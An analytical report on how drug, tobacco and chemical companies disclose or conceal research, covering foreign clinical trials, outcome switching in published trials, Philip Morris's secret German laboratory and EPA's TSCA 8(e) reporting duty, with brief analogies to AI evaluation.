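The fullest official study of foreign trials dates from 2010, when the Office of Inspector General at the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), published *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials*. The report covers every drug and biological product application that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008 and that contained trial data. Of the 121 applications with enough information about locations, 97 (80%) contained data from at least one foreign site, and ten relied on foreign data alone. Foreign sites made up 54% of all sites and enrolled 78% of participants. A few very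 large trials of biological products, one of which enrolled almost 83,000 people in Sweden, raised the second figure considerably. For drugs alone, the foreign share of participants was 57%.

FDA staff had inspected 45 of the 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 102 of the 5,459 domestic ones (1.9%). They had inspected sites in 20 of the 72 countries involved. They had inspected none in Peru, which had more than 13,600 participants. Each inspection cost about $40,000 at home or abroad, but officials said foreign ones were harder to arrange. Inspectors abroad usually had a week, including travel, and needed visas and translators.

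The FDA was more careful than these percentages suggest. It chose which sites to inspect mainly by their number of participants, and it inspected at least one site for almost every application for a new product. About 60% of the foreign sites were in Western Europe, where national regulators may carry out their own inspections, although they don't have to share the findings with the FDA.

A low inspection rate matters less for selective disclosure than for fraud. Inspectors check whether the data in an application match the hospital's records, which can expose invented patients but not a separate trial that the company never mentioned. The inspector general's sample has the same limitation because it consists of approved applications, which leaves out every foreign trial that companies never submitted.

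In the study, several FDA reviewers said that companies were increasingly running early trials abroad without INDs. Unless a company consults the agency in some other way, the FDA cannot know that such a trial is taking place. Nobody could say how many there were. The inspector general recommended that the FDA monitor the trend, and the agency agreed to look into whether it could count applications that contained data from these trials. Such a count would come years late, after companies had finished their trials and applied for approval, and would omit the drugs they had dropped.

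Moving a phase 1 trial abroad reduces the regulator's knowledge more than the public's. Phase 1 trials are exempt from the US registration duty wherever they happen, and the FDA doesn't disclose the existence of an investigational new drug application (IND) unless it is already public. The FDA may therefore know about a phase 1 trial in Ohio that the public doesn't. If the company runs the trial in Australia without an IND, the FDA may not know about it either.

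### Whether rules push trials abroad

Opponents of regulation often warn that strict rules will drive research to laxer countries. In *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California*, Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022) looked for this effect after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 and California passed its Consumer Privacy Act a few weeks later.

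They counted new trials each month from January 2011 to July 2021, using 249,387 entries on ClinicalTrials.gov and 578,910 on a World Health Organization platform that combines registries from around the world. One group included the countries that apply the European law, those whose privacy protections the EU accepts as adequate, and the US. The comparison group included all other countries. For each group, they projected the trend from before May 2018 and checked whether later counts departed from it.

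Phase 1 and phase 2 trials rose significantly above the old trend in the countries without such laws. Industry-funded trials there grew by 18%, while the number in the other group didn't change. Growth tended to be larger in countries with weaker civil liberties (correlation −0.48). Among countries with at least 250 trials, the biggest increases were in Pakistan, Turkey, Mexico, Hong Kong and Egypt. The home countries of scientists publishing trial results did not shift in the same way, which Yom-Tov and Ofran took as a sign that researchers had stayed where they were and sent their trials elsewhere.

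This is weak evidence that trials moved. Yom-Tov and Ofran didn't trace any trial, or any company's trials, from one country to another. If research in Turkey grew for local reasons and research in Germany stayed level, their method would show the same pattern. On ClinicalTrials.gov they found no significant fall in the countries with privacy laws. The World Health Organization data showed some falls, but the one in phase 3 trials occurred in every group of countries, so privacy laws can't easily explain it.

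The analysis also uses May 2018 as the start date for both laws, although California's did not take effect until January 2020, and it treats the whole US as covered. Registration is voluntary for many trials, so if researchers in some countries just began registering more of them, that would look like growth in research. Yom-Tov and Ofran acknowledge that they can't prove the laws caused the change and that registries are imperfect records.

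Even if they are right, privacy laws are a poor stand-in for disclosure duties. A privacy law makes a trial harder to run because it restricts how researchers collect and share patients' data, whereas a duty to publish is little burden until the results are in, and is most burdensome when they are bad.

Neither Yom-Tov and Ofran nor the US government's work on offshoring tests whether a duty to publish drives trials abroad. One could test this using the 2017 rule, which widened the duty for phase 2 trials but not for phase 1 trials. If companies were moving trials abroad to avoid disclosure, the share of trials with no US link should have risen faster after 2017 in phase 2 than in phase 1. However, other factors were also moving phase 1 trials abroad in those years, which would make the comparison less reliable.

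Cunningham and colleagues measured the improvement in reporting after 2017 among phase 2 trials with at least one US site. If companies had stopped using US sites for the trials they most wanted to hide, the reporting rate among the remaining trials would have risen even if no more results became public. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale, and companies had little reason to do it, since the FDA has never fined anyone for a missing result. The main benefit to a company would be that its trial had no public entry showing that the result was overdue.

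### Speed, money and patients

The recent move of phase 1 trials abroad is good evidence that companies go for reasons other than avoiding US disclosure rules. These trials are exempt from US registration, so a company doesn't escape any US duty to publish by running one in Sydney or Shanghai. Yet US officials worry most about this phase. According to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to bring early research back to the US, China's share of the world's phase 1 trials passed the US share in 2021. In 2024 China registered more than 7,100 trials of all kinds, 39% of the global total.

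Most explanations start with speed. In Australia a company notifies the regulator instead of waiting through a full review, and can begin within 70 days of submitting a final protocol. In the US, an IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, but there are longer waits before and after. HHS found that companies file the IND an average of 380 days after requesting a preliminary meeting with the FDA. Once the IND is in effect, ethics reviews and contract negotiations can delay the first patient's enrollment by up to 13 months. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) puts the length of a whole phase 1 trial at up to two years in the US, compared with nine months in China.

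Regulation accounts for only part of this. Companies spend some of the 380 days on manufacturing data and animal studies that the FDA wants, and some on studies that it doesn't want but that they do anyway because its guidance is unclear. They would need to do some of that work in any country. Budget talks between companies and hospitals, which can last months, have little to do with the FDA. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, gave a figure of 220 days for China, though Cooley describes the interval slightly differently from HHS. HHS chose its figures to make a case for reform, so they probably present the US unfavorably.

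Companies also run trials abroad to save money and find patients. Australia offers substantial tax incentives, according to DCRI's *As Early-Phase Trials Move Overseas, Experts Urge the U.S. to Act* (2026), an account of an expert meeting held by the Duke Clinical Research Institute. Larger pools of patients abroad let companies finish big trials sooner. In the US, fewer than 5% of cancer patients receive treatment within a trial, although more than 70% are willing. The inspector general added that some countries require local trials before they will approve a drug.

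Hiding results can still be a motive for going abroad, as it was for tobacco research in Germany. But drug companies have other strong reasons to run trials abroad, so a trial's location is very weak evidence that the company wanted to conceal something. A geographic rule may also miss more trials than its drafters intended, because trials fall outside it even when nobody is trying to avoid it.

### The US response in 2025 and 2026

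Makary suggested in late 2025 that companies should perhaps pay a higher fee when applying for approval of a drug if its phase 1 trial was held outside the United States, according to BioSpace's *FDA Eyes Higher User Fees for Companies Holding Phase I Studies Abroad*. By April 2026, the drug industry had negotiated a $2 million discount for first testing a drug in people in the United States, replacing a proposed $10 million penalty for doing so overseas, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026).

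In August the Trump administration proposed halving the application fee for companies whose data include at least one early trial "anchored" in the United States after October 1, 2027. A company could qualify with one such trial and run its others anywhere. Axios' *Trump administration puts "America First" twist on drug reviews* (2026) notes that Congress has to take up the package containing the proposal before the current fees expire in September 2027, and quotes an analyst who thought the fee cut was less certain to survive than the rest of the package.

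When industry negotiators proposed a definition of "anchored", FDA staff raised concerns about whether they could verify that a trial met it. These companies were asking for a discount, so they had every reason to supply proof. A regulator would find a trial's location much harder to establish if a company wanted to conceal it.

HHS is also trying to speed up American trials. The FDA has launched a pilot program in which universities and research contractors help companies prepare their investigational new drug applications (INDs). Companies had until October 30, 2026 to ask to join, and the first submissions should follow in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026). Members of both parties in Congress want to test a notification system like Australia's.

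None of these measures changes which foreign trials a company must register. If they work, more phase 1 trials will run under INDs, so the FDA will know about them, but the public won't unless the companies choose to register or publish them.

### Conditions on foreign data

A regulator can't easily police a hospital in another country, but it can refuse to consider data from trials run there. A company that wants to sell a drug in the US or Europe needs the regulator to accept its evidence, so the regulator can set conditions on that evidence wherever the trial took place.

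The US conditions for foreign trials without an IND are in 21 CFR 312.120, a regulation that took effect in October 2008. The FDA accepts such a trial as support for an application only if the company followed good clinical practice, an international standard that includes approval by an independent ethics committee and the informed consent of participants. The FDA must also be able to check the data through an on-site inspection if it considers one necessary. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the company must describe the investigators' qualifications, the research facilities, the protocol and results, and any incentives it gave participants. It must also hand over patients' case records if the FDA asks. Before 2008, the main condition was that companies follow either the 1989 Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles for medical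 research, or local law, whichever protected participants better.

The US conditions do not include prior registration. The Boston company could run its asthma trial without telling anyone, then use the result in a US application if it was good.

A company applying to market a new drug in the US cannot lawfully leave out the bad trials. The eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* requires the application to contain reports of all investigations of the drug that the company sponsored, including controlled studies it stopped early or never fully analyzed. The application must also contain relevant information from any source, "foreign or domestic". This duty is much broader than registration because it has no geographic test and no exemption for phase 1. But the reports go to the FDA, not the public, and the FDA has no list of foreign trials to compare them with, so it largely has to trust the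 company to send everything.

Article 25 of the European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, in the chapter on application dossiers, lets a company rely on data from a trial only if the company registered that trial before it began, in a public register linked to the World Health Organization's platform. For trials that began before the regulation applied, later registration or publication in a peer-reviewed journal is enough. Trials outside the EU must also have met principles equivalent to the regulation's own on participants' safety and the reliability of data. Assessors must disregard data that don't comply.

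Article 25 covers applications to run a new trial in the EU or substantially change an existing one. The European Commission's *Clinical trials* page describes the registration condition more broadly, as applying to foreign trials that companies submit to market a drug.

The condition works because a company has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows the result. Suppose that a good result is worth $50 million to the company if Europe accepts it, and that a failure costs the company $10 million if the public knows the trial took place. With a 30% chance of success, registering is worth 30% of $50 million minus 70% of $10 million, or $8 million. Not registering is worth nothing, because Europe won't accept the data. So the company registers, and if it doesn't report the result, everyone can see that one is missing. Without the condition, the company would do better to keep the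 trial secret and submit the result only if it was good, which would be worth $15 million on average.

If the company thinks it has only a 10% chance of success, registering is worth minus $4 million, so it won't register and will give up the chance to use the data in Europe. With these invented numbers, the company registers only if it thinks its chance of success is above one in six. The condition therefore leads companies to register trials they have some hope for, but not those they expect to go badly. A company looking into a suspected side effect, for example, may not want to show the results to a regulator at all.

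All these conditions depend on the company needing the regulator's approval. AI developers can usually release a model without anyone's permission, so an AI rule that copied Article 25 would have to be tied to something else that developers want.

Even for drugs, the conditions don't apply to a trial that the company never submits. If the asthma drug harms patients in Brazil and Turkey, the Boston company can abandon it and never apply for approval anywhere. It then doesn't have to report the trial to the FDA. US rules don't even require it to keep the trial's records, because that requirement covers only studies that a company submits. Another company could then test a similar drug on new volunteers without knowing about the harm to the earlier patients.

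## Trials that report different outcomes from those they registered

A company can register a trial in its home country, post the results on time and still mislead readers by changing what counts as success. Most trials measure many things. Researchers name one or two of them as primary outcomes, which decide whether the trial succeeded, and the rest are secondary outcomes. Registries ask for both before the trial starts. Outcome switching means reporting a different measure of success from the one in the plan, without saying so. Researchers can drop the planned primary outcome, change when they measure it, promote a secondary outcome to primary, or add a new primary outcome.

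One team, for example, registered a trial of a focused-ultrasound brain treatment with the severity of complications as its primary outcome. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), the published article instead gave the primary outcome as the change in patients' hand tremor after three months. Someone who read only the article would not know that the registered primary outcome was a measure of safety.

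### Twenty chances of a positive result

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. An ineffective drug therefore has a 5% chance of a significant result on any one outcome. If a trial measures 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

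Half of these flukes would make the drug look harmful, so each outcome has a 2.5% chance of a fluke in the drug's favor. The chance of at least one such fluke among 20 outcomes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A company that chose its primary outcome after seeing the data could therefore present a worthless drug as a success about 40% of the time, compared with 2.5% if it kept to one planned outcome.

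Outcomes in real trials aren't independent. A patient who sleeps better will often score better on a depression questionnaire too, so a fluke is less likely among 20 related outcomes than among 20 unrelated ones. But researchers can also measure each outcome at several times and pick the best result. Switching outcomes also exaggerates the benefits of drugs that do work, because the most impressive of several results is probably partly due to luck.

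Readers could correct for chance findings if they knew how many outcomes the researchers had measured. If there were 20, they could require significance at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, which would bring the chance of at least one false positive back to about 5%. But readers have no reason to do this when an article presents the lucky outcome as the planned one.

### Registered plans and published articles

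One of the earlier comparisons, from 2009, covered 323 randomized trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from leading journals. Only 147 had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended. The others had no registry entry, a late one or a vague one. Of the 147, 46 (31%) showed some discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. The literature review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) still cites this figure. The direction of the discrepancy was clear in only 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favored a statistically significant result.

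Later work gives similar rates. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* pooled comparisons covering 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary outcome. These can't all be counted as outcome switching, because most of the comparisons didn't record whether researchers had disclosed the change. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* checked 466 articles and found that the primary outcomes differed completely from the registered ones in 124 and partly in 98. Disclosure was rare, and only four articles gave specific reasons.

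### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

The FDA has a better record of companies' plans than the public does. A company that wants a trial to support an application must give the agency a protocol in advance, then report the results using the planned methods and submit the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the agency's reviews to check what doctors could read about 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004.

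The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Judging by the planned primary outcomes, the FDA considered 38 trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials appeared in journals. Among the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, three appeared as unsuccessful, and 11 appeared as successful. Nine of those 11 articles left out the planned primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a positive result on another outcome. A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), whereas the FDA counted 38 in 74 (51%).

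Turner and colleagues also calculated effect sizes, which show how much of the exaggeration came from missing trials and how much from misleading articles. An effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. In the FDA's data, the average effect size was 0.31 for all the trials and 0.37 for the published ones. The journal articles gave 0.41. So missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration, and the way articles reported the published trials accounts for the other 0.04. A list of trials would have alerted doctors to the missing trials but not to the misleading articles. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies or journals were to blame.

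### Large heart trials before and after 2000

If naming outcomes in advance restrains researchers, positive results should become rarer as registration spreads. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

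Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to promote those results, between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That would have been close to the success rate of the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the fall, and they could rule out some alternative explanations better than others. The later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Commercial influence should have produced more positive results, not fewer, and companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help,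 and the institute had become much more involved in designing and running trials.

The dates are another reason for caution. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began in the 1990s, and ClinicalTrials.gov didn't open until 2000, so many of these trials were probably under way before then. Registering a trial partway through may still stop researchers from switching outcomes once they see the results, but it doesn't prove what they originally planned. Registration may well have contributed to the fall, but this study can't show how much.

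### The COMPare project

These studies examined articles years after doctors had read them. Ben Goldacre, who also worked on the Oxford audit of missing results, wanted to correct articles as they came out. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT lets researchers change outcomes after a trial begins if the article declares and explains the change.

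For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol that showed the outcomes planned before the trial began. If there wasn't a public one, the researcher used the last registry entry from before the trial's start. The researcher then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome, and for new outcomes that the authors hadn't declared as new. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. Each trial took one to seven hours. If the team found discrepancies, it wrote to the journal within its deadline for letters and put all the underlying data online.

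Only nine of the 67 trials needed no correction. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and 13 trials had at least one primary outcome that the article didn't report. The articles also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, an average of more than five per trial.

| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
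| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 online, two of them also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, 18 of them in print. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction for one trial, and no other journal formally corrected a trial's outcomes.

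The team did not judge whether the changes made treatments look better, so its figures don't show how many of the 58 articles misled doctors about a treatment. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review that addresses this question, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015). Eight studies in the review examined the effect of switching outcomes, and switching favored significant results in half of the trials. The true share is probably higher, because researchers often couldn't see every outcome a trial had measured.

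### How editors and authors replied

The most reasonable objection was that plans can be wrong. Editors at *Annals* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship", and that in their experience planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor. For example, researchers in one *Lancet* trial had planned to compare how long patients stayed in hospital. A treatment that kills patients quickly also shortens their stay, so the researchers reported survivors' stays and the time to death separately. This change was sensible, and CONSORT requires only that such changes be reported, but the article didn't mention it.

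PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure, had a stronger defense. Its researchers had published a detailed analysis plan before unblinding the data, when they couldn't yet know which patients had taken which drug, so they couldn't pick the outcome on which their favored drug did best. In a companion paper on the authors' replies, Goldacre and colleagues answered that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after the trial starts. They are right about the guideline, but following it means that their count includes changes that were unlikely to bias anything. Readers still need the declaration, because they can't easily check what the researchers knew when they made the change.

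The *Annals* editors distrusted the registries, describing entries as often vague or outdated, and said that they relied mainly on protocols. They had a point about vagueness, since *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 12.8% of 538 preregistered outcomes were completely defined. But even an outdated entry is useful, because it records what researchers planned before they had results. And none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so readers couldn't check the reported outcomes against one, as the editors preferred. One article said that its protocol was available on request, but when the COMPare team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

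The PATHWAY-2 trial listed three different sets of planned outcomes at about the same time, in two registries and a protocol. Researchers with several sets of planned outcomes can point to whichever one fits their results. An AI developer with two risk frameworks, such as OpenAI, could do something similar.

The *New England Journal* told the COMPare team that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and had no space for every outcome. But its articles added an average of three undeclared outcomes each, which makes lack of space a weak excuse. Its editors also said that interested readers could compare the registered and reported outcomes themselves, though this takes several hours and few readers will do it. The editors sent journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues say that all six criticisms were wrong. In one, the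 editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it ended. The COMPare team acknowledged two errors of its own, out of 756 discrepancies.

Twenty teams of authors replied to the published letters. One team objected in the *BMJ* that COMPare exaggerated the problem by counting the same questionnaire at different times as separate outcomes. COMPare had found 21 undeclared outcomes in that team's trial alone, so this way of counting does inflate the average. But there is good reason for it, because changing the time of measurement is a common way to switch outcomes. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that such changes accounted for 32 of the 76 gastroenterology trials with a major discrepancy.

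### Trials of AI tools in medicine

Doctors also run trials of AI tools, such as software that helps with diagnosis. These medical trials don't test what general AI models can do. In *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) found 1,106 completed trials of such tools, only 101 of which had posted results in a registry. They could compare registry results with journal articles for 26 trials.

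None of the 28 articles about these trials matched the registry completely. Fifteen reported fewer secondary outcomes than the registry did, 15 reported fewer adverse events, and two reported fewer primary outcomes. The sample is small, and trials with results in both a registry and an article are unusual, so these rates may not apply to other trials of AI tools. Because He and colleagues compared the articles with the registry's results rather than with the original plan, they would have missed any switch that researchers made in both.

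### Making a plan hard to ignore

A plan deters researchers from switching outcomes only if it is precise, it is dated before the results, and someone compares it with the report. Public registries record the date. For precision, Ying and colleagues want each entry to state what the researchers will measure, with what instrument, when, and how they will turn the measurements into a result. Researchers who register only "depression" still have dozens of choices, but very few remain if they specify the share of patients whose score on a named questionnaire halves within eight weeks. The equivalent for an AI evaluation would name the benchmark, the checkpoint, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.

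Often nobody compares a trial's reported outcomes with its registered ones. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (2013) surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial for a journal, and only a third had looked at its registry entry. Sending reviewers the registered details may not help much, since journals that did so in one experiment found no effect on discrepancies. Making the comparison one person's job may work better. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a pilot in which two journals did this. Authors addressed most of the discrepancy reviewers' comments, but the pilot covered only 21 manuscripts and wasn't designed to measure how much outcome switching it prevented.

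The COMPare team dropped its plan to continue monitoring, partly because the work took so long. Software can now do much of it. Ying and colleagues used language models to compare the outcomes registered in advance for 150 trials with those in the latest registry entries. The models caught 96% of the removed outcomes and 98% of the added ones, for $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. The comparison didn't include journal articles, so it would miss a switch that appeared only there. Cheaper checking also won't help much if editors can ignore the results, as most did with COMPare's letters.

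## Company studies kept from regulators in tobacco and chemicals

The COMPare team could catch outcome switching because it could compare each article with an earlier plan. Outsiders can't make that comparison when a company keeps the whole study secret. Philip Morris, the American cigarette maker, kept studies secret for years by running its most sensitive research in a German laboratory and hiding its connection to the lab. American chemical companies left thousands of reports in their own files, although a federal law had required them since 1977 to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about serious hazards.

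### Why Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Cologne

When the families of dead smokers sued, tobacco companies said they knew of no link between smoking and disease. A Philip Morris scientist summed up this position in 1980: "Within our laboratories no work is being conducted on biological systems." By then the company had owned a biological laboratory for most of a decade. *The whole truth and nothing but the truth* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2005) reconstructs this history from the company's own files.

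In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, a vice-president at Philip Morris, argued that the company needed its own biological data so that other people's findings wouldn't take it by surprise. The next year he proposed an in-house laboratory to expose animals to smoke and test for cancer. Joseph Cullman, the chairman and chief executive, had "serious reservations" but was willing to pay for research in Europe, which he thought carried less risk of "unattractive repercussions in this country". In 1970 a laboratory in Cologne called INBIFO came up for sale, and Wakeham recommended buying it. He wrote that the company could use it for "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country".

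Philip Morris's motive for going to Germany is documented, whereas the location of a drug trial is weak evidence of motive. Wakeham had called an in-house laboratory the most economical and effective choice, so the company did not choose Germany to save money.

The company bought INBIFO through a Swiss subsidiary and then kept its distance:

- Philip Morris decided which studies INBIFO would run.
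- Cigarette samples went to Fabriques de Tabac Réunies, a subsidiary in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, which sent them on to Cologne.
- INBIFO ran the experiments and reported to a "co-ordinator", Ragnar Rylander, who for most of this time was a professor at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden.
- Rylander summarized the reports for Thomas Osdene, a senior scientist at Philip Morris in the United States.

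Philip Morris's Swiss subsidiary listed Rylander as a consultant. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* reports that Philip Morris gave him $150,000 a year in pay and other compensation starting in the 1980s.

Executives enforced the arrangement. In 1977 a researcher at the Swiss site suggested posting samples straight to INBIFO. A senior executive reprimanded him, told him to retrieve every copy of his letter, and offered a "dummy" mailing address in Cologne if going through Neuchâtel was too awkward. In a handwritten note, Osdene allowed phone calls and telexes, since the telexes would be destroyed, and asked for important documents to be sent to his home, where he would act on them and then destroy them. Ian Uydess, a former employee, declared in 1996 that hardly anyone at Philip Morris knew anything about INBIFO and that staff sometimes passed on results by word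 of mouth. He described an "inner company" that ran its own investigations.

### What the unpublished smoke studies found

A smoker draws mainstream smoke through the cigarette. Sidestream smoke drifts off the burning tip between puffs and makes up most of the smoke that people nearby breathe in. In the 1980s, tobacco companies denied that this smoke harmed anyone.

INBIFO exposed rats to mainstream and sidestream smoke for 21 days and reported the results in 1982. All the rats were exhausted after each day's exposure. The mainstream group had recovered by the next morning, but rats in the sidestream groups still had shaggy fur and wheezed. Sidestream smoke also did more damage to the lining of the nose. The laboratory estimated that producing the same effects would take two to four times as much mainstream smoke, measured by the weight of its particles. In a letter to Osdene that January,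 Rylander wrote that nobody had seen such extensive hardening of the tissue in these animals before.

Researchers who later went through the files found that this result was not isolated. Schick and Glantz, in *In vivo experiments with sidestream cigarette smoke at Philip Morris Co*, counted at least 36 sidestream experiments at INBIFO between 1981 and 2000. One experiment could generate many reports, and Diethelm and colleagues traced more than 800 on the subject from 1981 to 1989 alone. *Philip Morris toxicological experiments with fresh sidestream smoke* concluded from the experiments as a whole that inhaled sidestream smoke was about four times as toxic per gram of particles as mainstream smoke, and that its residue caused two to six times as many tumors per gram when painted on skin. These findings bore directly on the debate governments were then having about secondhand smoke, though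 rat studies couldn't settle how many people it was killing.

INBIFO didn't publish a paper on sidestream smoke until 1994. Some of its papers on other subjects were useful to the industry. One linked lung cancer to green tea, and others questioned the chemical markers scientists use to measure people's exposure to smoke. INBIFO also ran experiments privately so that Philip Morris would know what results to expect before recommending that the German cigarette makers' association support "independent" versions of them.

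### How the files came out, and the company's answer

The documents became public because American states sued the tobacco industry, not because a regulator discovered them. Under a 1998 settlement with Minnesota, six companies had to open millions of pages of internal records, and a national settlement then put most of these companies' files online.

Pascal Diethelm and Jean-Charles Rielle, two anti-smoking campaigners in Geneva, publicly accused Rylander in 2001 of hiding his ties to the industry. He sued them for libel. The case brought out more documents, and in December 2003 the Geneva court found their statements true. Martin McKee, their co-author, testified in the case. In slides on the National Academies website, McKee recalled that as a journal editor he had published a paper by Rylander on the wives of smokers and non-smokers, then heard about the undeclared links, which Rylander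 denied.

Diethelm and colleagues are hardly neutral, and they chose which documents to quote out of millions. But their account relies mainly on Philip Morris's own words, and the company's later statements don't contradict its outline. Executives testified under oath about the company's relationship with INBIFO, which they described as the world's leading center for inhalation studies. The company still rejected the statement that secondhand smoke causes disease in its April 2002 filing in an American court. In one document that counts in the company's favor, a senior executive in 1997 urged two colleagues to make sure that INBIFO's studies of secondhand smoke went to scientific journals. Diethelm and colleagues found that the important results on the dangers of sidestream smoke still didn't appear.

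In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled against Philip Morris and other tobacco companies in a case about the industry's conduct over 50 years. She found that they had deceived the public about secondhand smoke and "suppressed research", according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

Keeping the research in Germany protected the company less than it had hoped. In 1990 its lawyers advised that American courts could demand documents held at INBIFO. At about that time, the laboratory's papers began to refer to smoking more often in their titles. Only eight of its 53 papers from 1972 to 1989 had titles mentioning tobacco, cigarettes, nicotine or lung cancer, compared with 48 of 76 from 1990 to 1998. Diethelm and colleagues suspect that the legal advice prompted the change, though their only evidence is the timing. Until then, the work had stayed secret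 mainly because of the chain of intermediaries and because few people knew about it.

### A duty that begins with knowledge

Philip Morris had no general legal duty to publish its research or send it to a regulator. Chemical companies do have a reporting duty under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which took effect on January 1, 1977. Anyone who manufactures, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform EPA if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless they know that EPA already has the information.

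So the reporting trigger is what a company knows. It makes no difference whether the company set out to test the chemical, finished the study or ever sold the product. EPA has spelled out what counts as obtaining information:

- A company has obtained information as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it has done so, according to EPA's *Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy; Notification of Substantial Risk* (1978).
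- Drafts, letters, phone calls and remarks at private meetings all count, and so do preliminary results. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) adds that the evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, and usually isn't.
- A company also "knows" whatever a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to know. It doesn't have to search for bad news. But EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of questions and answers updated in July 2025, warns that negligence or deliberate avoidance is no excuse.

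For the most serious effects, such as cancer and birth defects, a company must report without first considering whether anyone is likely to be exposed. This also applies to chemicals still in research and development. The company may not weigh a chemical's economic benefits against its risk. Companies originally had 15 working days to report and now have 30 calendar days.

The law also makes it risky for a company to rely on its staff to keep quiet. Any employee who can understand the information's significance must personally report it to EPA, unless the company has set up a procedure for reporting internally. The company must then tell the employee whether it passed the information on and, if it didn't, remind the employee of the right to go to EPA directly. The executives in charge remain personally liable whether or not the company has such a procedure.

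Once EPA has a health study, companies generally can't keep it confidential, unlike the trial reports in a drug application.

The duty has gaps. The act doesn't cover tobacco, or drugs, food and pesticides, which have their own laws. A company that has stopped handling a chemical doesn't have to report what it later learns about that chemical. And because companies report only bad news, EPA has no list of studies to check their reports against. If a company sends nothing, it may have run no tests, found nothing alarming or hidden what it found.

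### Studies done abroad or by another company

Unlike the rule for drug trials, Section 8(e) applies regardless of where a study was done. A toxicity study done in Cologne falls under it once someone at the American company has the result and can understand it. Outside laboratories and consultants don't have to report what they find, but the companies that hire them do, so a company can't avoid the duty by hiring someone else to run the test.

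The rule is harder to apply to affiliates. Suppose an American company sells a solvent, and a German sister company finds that the solvent causes tumors in rats. If the German company emails the result to a toxicologist at the American company, the 30 days to report begin. If nobody at the American company hears of the result, the company may have nothing to report. EPA could argue that a prudent company would have known, or that the American company's managers had arranged not to be told. It would need evidence for either claim, and most of it would be in Germany.

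EPA (2024) explained that, under a related rule on the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, the American manufacturer or importer is responsible for reporting properly, "notwithstanding the complexity of its own business structure", even if a foreign parent files the report. This doesn't settle when an American company "obtains" a study that its parent is holding.

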